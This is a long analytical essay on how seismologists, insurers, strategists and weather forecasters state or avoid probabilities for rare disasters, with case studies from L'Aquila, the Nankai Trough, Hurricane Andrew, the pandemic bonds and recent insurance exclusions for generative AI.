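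At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people and drove more than 65,000 from their homes. In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and falsely reassuring people who might otherwise have slept outdoors, but many scientists abroad protested that the court had punished the seven for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

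Yoshihiro Hiramatsu, a seismologist at Kanazawa University in Japan, handled a similar swarm differently after it began in late 2020 at the tip of the Noto Peninsula. In the Seismological Society of Japan collection, he recalls telling local reporters from autumn 2021 that an earthquake of magnitude 6 to 7 was possible. He warned of violent shaking across the north of the peninsula and of a tsunami if a fault under the sea ruptured, and he briefed the mayor of the nearest city. A magnitude 6.5 earthquake followed in May 2023 and a magnitude 7.6 earthquake on 1 January 2024. Hiramatsu avoided the Italian mistake without giving a probability, but his listeners could not tell from "possible" how urgent the danger was.

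### Publishing a chance below 1%

Jordan's commission, which the Italian government set up after the L'Aquila earthquake, recommended that governments give the public regularly updated short-term probabilities from an authoritative source. It warned that if officials say nothing, the public will hear from amateurs like Giuliani instead.

Forecasters can calculate short-term probabilities because one earthquake often triggers others. Larger earthquakes trigger more, and the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first earthquake, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. Forecasters then use the Gutenberg–Richter rule, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, to estimate the chance of a very large one. If they expect ten more earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above in the coming week, the chance of one of magnitude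 7 or above is about 1%.

During a swarm, the chance of a large earthquake can rise a hundredfold or more and still be under 1% a day. Suppose the daily chance rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A town that evacuated on every such day would do so about 1,000 times for each large earthquake, and residents would soon stop leaving. But a precaution is worthwhile if its burden is less than a thousandth of the loss it would prevent. Moving a bookcase away from a bed easily meets that standard, and spending a few nights with relatives in a safer house might too.

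The commission therefore wanted governments to weigh the costs and benefits in advance and decide what probability should trigger each response. It also wanted forecasters to keep testing their models on future earthquakes. It conceded that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to the protection long-term ones already provide.

Governments have taken up this advice slowly, and most countries have no earthquake forecasting system. Italy has produced weekly forecasts since 2013 but has not made them public, according to *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024). New Zealand has published forecasts since a large earthquake in 2010. The US Geological Survey issues them only after a large earthquake, and has done so for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018.

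Even aftershock forecasts can give people false reassurance. Japan used a method that ignored the possibility that a larger earthquake would follow. In 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed 28 hours later. Japan's meteorological agency then stopped issuing aftershock forecasts for the first week after an earthquake. Mizrahi and colleagues note that more than a tenth of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or above between 1980 and 2019 had a larger one nearby within 60 days.

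### Two figures for one trough

Until September 2025, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee gave about an 80% chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake along the Nankai Trough within 30 years. It then replaced this figure with two ranges, 60–90% or higher and 20–50%, although nothing new had happened in the trough. The committee had changed its methods, as the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion explains in its official overview, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025).

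The higher range depends on data from a single harbour, Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku. Great earthquakes lift the port, and researchers have used old records to estimate how far it rose in 1707, 1854 and 1946. The model assumes that a larger slip releases more strain, so the plates need longer to build it up again. The central estimates fit this assumption very well, at about 80 years per metre in both completed intervals. The port rose 1.83 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose 1.13 metres in 1854, and the next came after about 91 years. At that rate, the rise of 1.02 metres in 1946 would put the next earthquake around 2028.

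But two intervals are very little evidence, and the old measurements are poor. The estimated rise in 1854 has a standard deviation of 0.52 metres, nearly half the estimate. If the true rise was that much higher or lower, the wait after 1854 would imply a wait after 1946 of between 56 and 152 years.

The old figure of 80% did not account for these errors. The new calculation does, and it allows for strain building up unevenly. The committee ran it 100,000 times and published a range containing 70% of the resulting probabilities, so by its own estimate there is a 30% chance that the right figure lies outside that range. The committee uses "about 90% or higher" for any probability of 94.5% or more.

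The lower range uses only the dates of past earthquakes. The committee took the six great earthquakes since 1361, a period in which historians probably missed none, and found an average gap of about 117 years. It uses the same method for most other ocean trenches, where it has no record like Murotsu's. The committee also had to choose whether to count the 1605 earthquake, which may have been of a different kind. Leaving it out would raise the average gap to 146 years and lower the probability.

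The probability grows with time in both models. By January 2026, the time since the last earthquake was 83% of the average interval between earthquakes in the uplift model and 68% in the model that uses only dates.

In 2013, the committee had already calculated a probability of 10–30% from the dates of past earthquakes, but it put this range in the explanatory notes. It gave only the uplift model's 60–70% in the main text and updated only that figure each year. It had kept the uplift model largely because it had used it in its 2001 assessment. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion also left out its usual grade for the reliability of the evidence, partly because the model was not established. In 2025, after criticism from experts and questions in parliament, the committee moved the lower range into the main text.

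The committee declined to rank the models scientifically because there is no established explanation of how these earthquakes arise and each model has its strengths. The next 30 years may not settle which is better, since neither a great earthquake nor its absence would be strong evidence. If the uplift model gives a 75% chance and the dates model 35%, the midpoints of their ranges, a great earthquake in that time would favour the uplift model by about 2 to 1, and its absence would favour the dates model by 2.6 to 1.

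The committee nevertheless advised officials who need a number to emphasize the higher range, 60–90% or higher, on the principle of "when in doubt, act". It prefers that they first tell residents that the danger is in Rank III, the highest of its three ranks, which starts at a 26% chance within 30 years. It places both models in that rank, although the lower range starts at only 20%. The committee added that plans based on the old 80% remain sound, since the higher range includes it.

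This caution is reasonable, because underestimating the danger could lead to far more deaths than overestimating it. A severe earthquake is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, but its severity is not evidence that it is likely. A planner who chooses the higher probability because the earthquake would be terrible, and then multiplies it by the expected deaths, counts the severity twice.

Emphasizing one region's danger can also make people elsewhere feel safe. Hiramatsu recalls fearing that publicity about a fault zone under the city of Kanazawa would suggest that the northern Noto Peninsula faced little risk. In 2007, while he was considering how to warn people there, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the peninsula.

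Some local officials disliked having two figures. According to Tokyo Weekender, the mayor of Shizuoka called them "extremely confusing", and the mayor of Tokoname feared that the wider range would make residents less careful. Officials in Kochi Prefecture, where Murotsu lies, expected to focus on the higher figure. Tokushima Prefecture's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価改訂について* (2025) gave its assembly both ranges in a table, with the shared Rank III beside them. During the revision, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion received a suggestion to collect evidence on how residents understand probabilities.

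The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion left both 30-year ranges unchanged in its January 2026 annual update, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026). The update also explains that the committee introduced ranks because the public may struggle to understand probabilities or may underestimate them.

### What does 0.7 ± 0.1 mean?

American seismologists have dealt with competing models by combining them. In 1999, more than 100 experts convened by the US Geological Survey estimated a 70% chance, plus or minus 10%, of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. One of their three models was the time-predictable model, which also produced Japan's old 80% estimate, according to Stanford News. The experts weighted the alternatives for each uncertain choice, including the choice of model, and combined them in one calculation. This gave planners a single number,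 but it depended on the experts' judgment of how much weight each alternative deserved.

The statisticians Freedman and Stark argued in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009) that no standard interpretation of probability makes sense of the result. *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a Minimally Sufficient blog post about their paper, goes through the interpretations. With dice, people can count equally likely outcomes, but earthquakes have no comparable set of outcomes to count. A long-run frequency requires repetition, and the years from 2000 to 2030 will happen only once. The figure could be a degree of belief, but then it is unclear why anyone should care what these experts believe.

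Freedman and Stark preferred to treat the probability as a number in a model, which may or may not correspond to anything in the world. The model mixes geological maps, physics, simulations, rules of thumb and expert opinion. They called the estimate "shaky" and thought the same of its stated uncertainty of ± 0.1.

The best reply is that 0.7 is a degree of belief for which the experts had good reasons. They had to fit their estimate to measurements. Over the long run, movement on the region's faults must match the motion of the plates, about 1.5 inches a year. A trench across the Hayward Fault, on the eastern side of the bay, showed four to seven large earthquakes in 2,200 years. Anyone who prefers 0.3 has to explain which measurements or weights are wrong. A homeowner deciding whether to pay to strengthen a house also has to rely on some estimate of the odds, and a guess would be based on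 much less evidence.

This reply doesn't justify treating the ± 0.1 as an error bar on a degree of belief, because a range of possible values averages out to one probability, as with the two jars of marbles. But the ± 0.1 can describe analytic confidence, meaning how far the estimate might move with new data or methods. It has done well by that standard. USGS's *Summary of Main Results* gave 62% for 2003–2032 and the agency later gave 72% for 2014–2043, both between 60% and 80%. However, successive estimates from the same agency share much of their data and could share the same mistakes.

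## How do insurers price disasters, and when do they refuse?

An insurer that sells earthquake cover in the San Francisco Bay region has to set a price before statisticians agree on what 0.7 ± 0.1 means. Suppose it charges $1,000 a year for a policy that pays $100,000 after a destructive earthquake. If the chance of one is more than 1% a year, the insurer loses money on average, even before it pays its staff. Any insurer that offers the policy at that price is therefore acting as if the chance were lower. The first principle in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021), written for the people who calculate American premiums, is that a rate is "an estimate of the expected value of future costs".

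A premium can imply a probability that nobody chose. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge. In his next letter to shareholders, Warren Buffett admitted that his company, Berkshire Hathaway, had overlooked or dismissed the possibility of large-scale terrorism losses when it set prices, so its premiums implied a probability of about zero.

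### What a premium contains

A premium has to cover the expected loss (the probability times the payout), the insurer's expenses and a charge for risk. The risk charge depends on whether losses come one at a time or together. If an insurer covers 10,000 identical houses, each with a one in 200 chance per year of a $100,000 loss, the expected annual loss is $500 a house, or $5 million in all.

If the danger is ordinary house fires, which start independently, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year. It will receive no more than about 70 in 199 years out of 200, so $2 million of capital on top of the expected loss is enough for almost any year. If the danger is an earthquake that destroys all the houses at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 200. To survive that year it needs about $1 billion of capital. The investors who provide it could lose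 everything, so they want a higher return than safe government bonds pay.

*Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements* (Kreps, 1990) defines the risk charge as the cost of the extra capital an insurer needs to keep its chance of ruin the same when it takes on new business. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, often needs less extra capital than a local insurer. The capital behind its Californian policies can also support Japanese earthquake and Florida hurricane policies, because disasters in these places seldom happen in the same year. The following invented figures assume that investors want a return 4 percentage points above the safe rate, and that the reinsurer needs a quarter of the local insurer's capital.

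| Per house, per year | Fires | Earthquake, global reinsurer | Earthquake, local insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Expenses | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Risk charge (4% of extra capital) | $8 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Premium | $708 | $1,700 | $4,700 |

Most of the earthquake premium pays for capital. If the chance of the earthquake doubled to 1% and the reinsurer needed no more capital, its premium would rise only from $1,700 to $2,200. Reinsurers can therefore work with a rough probability, and they often have to. The actuary Clark (2021) describes a "pricing paradox" in which the insurer would rather keep the risk if past losses are stable enough for a reinsurer to price the contract precisely.

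The risk charge also makes it hard for outsiders to infer a probability from a price. Someone who divided the reinsurer's $1,700 by the $100,000 payout would get 1.7%, more than three times the true chance.

Catastrophe bonds are priced more openly. Investors put up money, receive regular payments, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. In May 2026 the World Bank issued a bond that gives Jamaica $200 million of hurricane cover for four seasons. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts the annual chance of any payout at 3.86%, the chance of a full payout at 1.08%, and the expected loss at 2.48% of the sum insured. Investors receive 6.75% a year for taking the risk, about 2.7 times the expected loss.

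### From simulated storms to an exceedance curve

Insurers get such probabilities from catastrophe models. According to the NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property*, a guide from the association of American state insurance regulators, a model begins with a large catalogue of simulated events, each with a size, location, path and yearly rate. The model then estimates the damage to each insured building and applies the terms of its policy.

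For example, a simulated hurricane might bring winds of 120 miles per hour to a certain street. A damage function, which relates wind speed to damage for each type of building, might put the loss for a $300,000 timber house at 20% of its value, or $60,000. If the owner must pay the first $10,000, the insurer pays $50,000. The model adds up the insurer's payments for all the insured houses and repeats the calculation for every storm in the catalogue.

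Sorting the results by size gives an exceedance probability curve. An insurer that simulated 10,000 years might find:

| Largest loss in the year, at least | Simulated years | Chance per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 500 | 5% | 20 years |
| $300 million | 100 | 1% | 100 years |
| $500 million | 50 | 0.5% | 200 years |
| $1 billion | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The insurer uses the average loss over the 10,000 years as the expected loss in its premiums. It uses the rare, large losses to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy. A second version of the curve adds up all the losses in each year. Insurers paid more attention to it after 2004 and 2005, when several costly hurricanes struck each season.

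### Hurricane Andrew and the 1-in-200 rule

Insurers used to estimate catastrophe losses from past averages. This works well for car crashes, but 20 years of hurricane claims may not include a single severe hurricane. Before Hurricane Hugo in 1989, no disaster had cost American insurers more than $1 billion, according to *Challenges Facing the Insurance Industry in Managing Catastrophic Risks* (Kleindorfer and Kunreuther, 1999).

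Karen Clark had founded a company, later called AIR Worldwide, that sold a hurricane model to about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers in London. When Hurricane Andrew came ashore just south of Miami on 24 August 1992, she ran the storm through the model and faxed clients an estimate that the industry would lose $13 billion. In Insurance Journal's *'The Phones Started Ringing Right Away'* (2022), she recalls that one client bet her £5 that losses would not exceed $6 billion. An AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012) that reactions to the fax ranged from "skepticism to outrage", and that losses eventually came to $15.5 billion. Nine insurers failed. Florida then charged the surviving insurers for the failed companies' claims, and a tenth insurer failed.

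Insurers, rating agencies and regulators adopted catastrophe models after the storm. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a brochure from the company that now owns AIR, notes that natural disasters cost insurers $110 billion in 2011 without bankrupting any of them, and attributes this to the models. But Verisk sells the models, and the 2011 losses were spread across several countries rather than concentrated in one part of Florida, as the storm's were.

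Clark knew where Andrew had struck and how strong it was, so her success tested only how the model calculated damage, not its estimate of how often such storms occur. Modellers still disagree about the damage. For a repeat of Andrew today, Verisk and its rival RMS estimate insured losses of about $100 billion, while Clark's later company estimates $70 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026).

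In the European Union, an insurer must now have a probability for its worst losses. Under the Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, it must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next year, which means surviving all but the worst year in 200. Ekheden and Hossjer (2014) explain that the calculation must include catastrophes, using either a standard formula or, if regulators approve it, the insurer's own model. American regulators added hurricanes and earthquakes to their capital requirements in 2013 and now collect modelled losses from wildfires and severe thunderstorms.

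Under a fixed threshold, a small difference in probability can greatly change how much capital an insurer must hold. Suppose an insurer's only large exposure is an earthquake that would cost it $1 billion. If the chance is 0.6% per year, the 1-in-200 test requires capital for the full loss. If it is 0.4%, the earthquake falls below the test's 0.5% threshold and the test alone requires no capital for it, though seismologists often can't tell those two probabilities apart.

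### When the probability is in doubt

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report three surveys of how insurance professionals set prices when a probability is ambiguous, meaning that experts disagree about it. They sent the first to 1,165 actuaries, and 463 gave usable answers. One task was to price a warranty on 100,000 computers, each of which would cost $100 to repair. Each actuary set one price for a well-established chance of failure and another for an ambiguous one. The computers would fail either independently or all together. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss was $1 per computer, and the median answers implied these prices:

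| | Known chance | Ambiguous chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| All fail together | $1.22 | $11.11 |

Ambiguity alone roughly doubled the price, shared failure alone raised it by about a sixth, and the two together multiplied it by more than ten. These figures are rough because only about 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version.

Charging more for an ambiguous chance can make sense even when the failures are independent. If the chance is known to be 1%, the insurer can expect about 1,000 repairs. If it could equally well be 0.5% or 1.5%, the insurer faces about 500 repairs or about 1,500, because any mistake about the chance affects every warranty. This reasoning doesn't work when all the computers fail together, because there is only one event, and an average chance of 1% gives the same gamble whether or not the experts agree. The median actuary still charged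 as if the chance were 11%.

Ambiguity raised prices by the largest factor for the rarest events. For computers that would all fail together, ambiguity doubled the median price at a 10% chance of failure and multiplied it by ten at a 0.1% chance.

Some actuaries wrote down their calculations. One multiplied the expected loss by 1.25, labeled "Conf factor", when the probability was ambiguous, and by 1.0 when it was not. This actuary combined confidence and likelihood in one price, whereas intelligence analysts report them separately.

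The second survey went to underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, and 171 of them replied. One case was a factory with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in an earthquake, an expected loss of $10,000. The underwriters' average answers implied a premium of about $19,600 when the chance and the size of the loss were both known. This rose to $23,300 when the chance was ambiguous and to $29,400 when both were in doubt.

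Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price a year's cover against a $100,000 loss from flood, hurricane or fire. Depending on the scenario, two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of the loss, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one giving 0.5% and the other 2%. Average premiums were about 25% higher when the firms agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and about 30% higher when they disagreed.

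This is weaker evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity than it appears. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who simply used the midpoint would also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found an effect, but their accepted manuscript puts the expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). Median premiums rose by at least 50%, more than using the midpoint would produce, so insurers probably do dislike ambiguity to some degree.

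Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed reinsurers, but only 9% replied, so the researchers interviewed some reinsurers to find out when they would refuse cover. Most said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact, or couldn't tell how good their information was. They had reason to worry that the customer knew more than they did. For example, the owner of an underground fuel tank that has begun to leak will be especially keen to buy pollution cover at the average price.

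### When the losses come all at once

In January 1994 the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles cost insurers more than $12 billion. California required companies that sold home insurance to offer earthquake cover with it. By 1995 up to 90% of these companies had restricted sales of new home policies or stopped selling them, according to Kleindorfer and Kunreuther. They did so partly because the damage was much greater than experts had predicted, which raised doubts about the models, but mainly because they feared that another earthquake would bankrupt them.

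According to Kleindorfer and Kunreuther, an insurer chooses the highest chance of insolvency it will accept and sells only as many policies as that limit allows. If the local insurer in the earlier example had $200 million of capital and wanted to survive the earthquake, it could cover about 2,000 houses. Raising the price would hardly help, since each policy brings in a few thousand dollars and can cost $100,000. In 1996 California created a state-run earthquake insurer, with funding of up to $10.5 billion from insurers, reinsurers, policyholders and an outside investor.

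Nuclear war is the extreme case. The standard American home insurance policy excludes war, and treats any discharge of a nuclear weapon, even an accidental one, as an act of war. If the chance of a nuclear war that destroys a particular city were 0.1% a year, the expected loss on a $300,000 house there would be $300 a year, which many owners could afford. But the war would also destroy much of the property and many of the businesses in which insurers invest their capital, so nobody could pay the claims.

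Nuclear power stations can get insurance because insurers' share of any loss is limited. In 1957, when the United States had almost no experience of commercial reactors, insurers formed two pools to provide liability cover under a law that also gave the government a role. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, attribute such arrangements partly to ambiguity about the probability of an accident.

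Terrorism combined both problems. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion and brought claims for buildings, aircraft, injured workers and lives all at once. Nobody could say how often such attacks would happen. Reinsurers largely stopped covering terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal, and most states allowed insurers to exclude it.

In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing large losses. An insurer now bears losses up to 20% of its annual premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Total cover is capped at $100 billion a year. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and can recover money from policyholders afterwards, so it can run the programme without estimating the probability of an attack.

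Modelling companies now sell terrorism models, but Congress has repeatedly renewed the federal terrorism insurance programme, and in 2019 extended it to the end of 2027. This suggests that the size of the worst attack is a more lasting obstacle to private insurance than the lack of a probability, although insurers also have an interest in keeping free protection.

### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank arranged $425 million of pandemic cover for the world's poorest countries, using bonds and similar contracts. AIR modelled the probabilities, which appear in *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in Artemis' directory of catastrophe bonds.

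| Class | Main diseases | Chance of a payout per year | Expected loss per year | Investors' return for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flu, coronaviruses | 4.92% | 3.57% | 6.9% |
| B | Ebola, coronaviruses and others | 9.44% | 7.74% | 11.5% |

Investors don't seem to have demanded much extra for ambiguity. They received 1.9 times the expected loss on Class A and 1.5 times on Class B, compared with 2.7 times on Jamaica's hurricane bond. The World Bank sold more bonds than it first planned, at lower rates, because demand was strong. One likely attraction was that pandemics are largely unrelated to the hurricanes and earthquakes that most catastrophe bonds cover.

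The problem with the World Bank's pandemic bonds was their triggers, the conditions for a payout. Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, had promised that "with the first case" of Ebola, money would go out to stop it. But the 386-page prospectus set many conditions, as Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) recounts. One was a minimum number of deaths in a second country. By June 2019 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed almost 1,400 people and reached Uganda, but the bonds never paid out for it.

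For COVID-19, the conditions included a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak, 250 deaths in eligible countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases. AIR's first check in April 2020 found that growth was too slow. Its second, on 17 April, found that the outbreak had met the last condition on 31 March. The public health scholar Olga Jonas called the triggers "very late", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020).

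The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020) offers some defence of the scheme. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and 64 countries received $195.84 million. When the outbreak met the last condition for a payout, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases, although limited testing may have hidden many more. The World Bank did not renew the cover.

AIR had estimated the chance that an outbreak would meet the contract's conditions, not the chance that a poor country would need help, so a better estimate would not have made the money arrive sooner. Hurricane cover has less of this problem because a storm's air pressure is quick to measure and is a fair guide to its strength. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, it took nine days to confirm that a bond would pay the island its full $150 million.

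### Excluding AI

When many businesses began to use AI, their insurers neither mentioned it in policies nor charged for covering it, much as with terrorism before 2001. Verisk, which also writes standard policy forms for American insurers, responded with optional exclusions dated January 2026. One removes coverage for injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. It defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content such as text, images or code, according to the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

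By July 2026 insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these AI exclusion forms, a lawyer said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, including some from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026). An insurer with approval doesn't have to put the exclusion in every policy. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies still don't mention AI.

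Other insurers have set limits or agreed to cover part of the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that QBE had capped its cover for fines under the European Union's AI law at 2.5% of a policy's limit. Chubb had agreed to cover some AI risks, but not a failure that affected many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

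It may be hard to tell which claims an AI exclusion covers. If an employee edits an advertisement that a chatbot drafted, and a competitor sues over it, lawyers could argue about whether the claim arises from AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording of exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

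Insurers have few past AI claims from which to calculate a base rate, and thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. Chubb's terms suggest that it worries more about the second problem, since they exclude only widespread failures even though it has little history for single ones either. More claims data should help insurers price single failures, but it won't give them the capital to pay for a failure that hits thousands of customers at once.

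## What explains the differences?

An American official who declines to estimate the probability of nuclear war can give several reasons. There has never been such a war to learn from, the enemy reacts to whatever the United States does, and a published figure might weaken deterrence. The real reason could be any of these, or one the official doesn't mention, such as fear of blame. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by restating each as a general claim that could turn out to be false.

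| Explanation | Claim | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Experts give numbers when events repeat and outcomes soon follow | Words despite quick outcomes, or numbers without them |
| Requirement | They give numbers when a contract or rule needs one | No number despite a contract or rule, or numbers without either |
| Distrust | They give numbers when outsiders distrust their judgment | Outsiders who lose trust and get words |
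| Blame | They avoid numbers when a miss or false alarm brings blame | Experts who keep giving numbers despite the blame |
| Adversary | They avoid numbers when an opponent can react | Numbers for such dangers, or silence about dangers with no opponent |
| Harm | They avoid numbers when publishing one would do damage | No numbers even in secret |
| Training | They avoid numbers when they have learned to treat probability only as frequency | People with that training who give numbers for one-off events |

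Strategists and insurers differ in almost all these respects at once, so comparing whole professions does little to show which differences matter. Comparing two dangers that one profession treats differently is more useful, because training and culture stay roughly the same.

### Accidents and wars

Around 1960, engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed the fault tree to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to Boyer (2018), a NASA presentation. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Weapons engineers could therefore calculate the chance of something that had never happened. They put numbers on accidents, though hardly anyone did the same for war.

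Experts have estimated the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion even though no accident has ever caused one, so they evidently don't need a record of past disasters to give a number. They do need data on the parts of the system, which engineers can collect for a weapon but not for a crisis. A number was also required for weapons, because someone had to show that a weapon met the one-point safety rule's limit of one in a million, while no rule sets a limit for the chance of war.

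War also involves an adversary, and publishing an estimate of its likelihood might do harm. The contrast between accidents and war therefore fits four of the explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

The presence of an adversary does not by itself stop experts from estimating probabilities. The Department of Homeland Security puts probabilities on nuclear terrorism, and modelling companies sell insurers probabilities of terrorist attacks. Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, notes that Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat has experimented with numerical probabilities "to great effect". Its analysts also study foreign governments that hide and change their plans.

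Some officers argue that war is beyond prediction. In 2008 General James Mattis, later the US defence secretary, wrote that it was "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) calls people who take this position agnostics. He replies that if they were right, nobody could say that one plan had a better chance than another, and most arguments about foreign policy would be pointless. Mattis can still doubt that anyone's probability estimates are good enough to trust, but the same doubt applies to estimates about storms and rockets.

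Fear of harm also fails to explain why officials have not calculated the odds of war. If they kept quiet only to protect deterrence, they would have secret estimates. The National Academies committee that held classified meetings found few assessments of the overall risk, and the main one, at Strategic Command, was qualitative. Fear of harm can explain only why that assessment is secret.

### One pandemic, two professions

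Epidemiologists forecast the course of an outbreak under way but seldom give odds on the next pandemic. Neither danger involves an adversary, so facing one can't be the only reason experts avoid numbers. A difference in feedback fits this pattern well, since forecasters can check their predictions against daily case counts during an outbreak, while new pandemics are decades apart.

But feedback can't explain why catastrophe modellers publish annual probabilities of a new pandemic and public health doctors don't, because both groups face the same short list of past pandemics. Unlike the doctors, the modellers learned their methods from insurance and had customers who needed a figure. Investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds, for example, had to know their expected loss, so the modelling firm AIR calculated it.

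Training therefore remains a possible explanation, though not because experts who avoid numbers are unable to think in degrees of belief. The advisers who considered swine flu in March 1976 had private estimates, which they later revealed, but they thought it unprofessional to state a figure they couldn't call scientific. Intelligence officials can feel the same way. James Clapper was the director of national intelligence when President Obama's advisers gave their conflicting odds on bin Laden. Friedman recounts that Clapper, looking back in 2018, said percentages of confidence were not particularly meaningful because "it's all subjective judgment anyway".

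More training might not overcome this reluctance. The officials whose estimates improved after Friedman's two minutes of instruction had already agreed to give estimates, so their improvement is not evidence that training would make experts more willing to volunteer a number to a minister.

### Prices without probabilities

Insurers sell hurricane cover but exclude nuclear war, and the difference seems to be explained by whether their work requires a probability. They need one to price a hurricane policy, but not to exclude nuclear war. Hurricanes also happen often enough to study, so the feedback explanation predicts the same result.

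The requirement to produce a number explains less when insurers cover a danger they have not studied. They covered terrorism before September 2001 although hardly anyone had estimated the chance of an attack, and until Hurricane Andrew many based hurricane premiums on average past losses. A contract requires a price, but an insurer can set one without estimating the risk, by copying last year's price or leaving the danger out of the calculation.

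A rule that names a probability is harder to satisfy without numbers. Under Europe's solvency rules, an insurer has to estimate the loss it has a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding in a year, and a regulator checks the answer. A building code based on earthquake shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years requires someone to calculate how likely different levels of shaking are. American intelligence analysts give phrases instead, as ICD 203, the directive on intelligence writing, allows.

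Experts sometimes publish numbers without being required to. Lloyd's once published odds on a third world war, a risk it did not intend to insure, and research teams forecast COVID-19 deaths because they thought the forecasts would be useful. Weather forecasters do this on a much larger scale.

### Rain

Quick feedback alone does not explain which experts give probabilities, or when they start. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but they adopted probabilities at different times in different countries. In the United States, the first recognisably modern probability forecasts may date from 1920, according to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. A private company and the US Weather Bureau tried out rain probabilities in the 1950s, and the bureau adopted them nationwide in 1965. Canada followed in 1982,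 according to CMOS Archives' *Probability of Precipitation (PoP) in Public Forecasts Announced*, although its forecasters had received equally prompt feedback throughout the intervening 17 years.

Much of the resistance to probability forecasts came from meteorologists themselves. One of them, Edward Epstein, wrote in 1966 that probabilities would have spread much sooner if not for doubts about their use and meaning, "especially on the part of the meteorologists who must issue them". He told forecasters to treat a probability as a degree of belief, and to check that they would take either side of a small bet at the matching odds.

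Before seeing any results from the new forecasts, even Epstein thought that when forecasters said 50%, the true chance could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Later records justified much more confidence. Wilks cites a study of about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half of 1980 alone, and concludes that users can take such probabilities at face value. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail.

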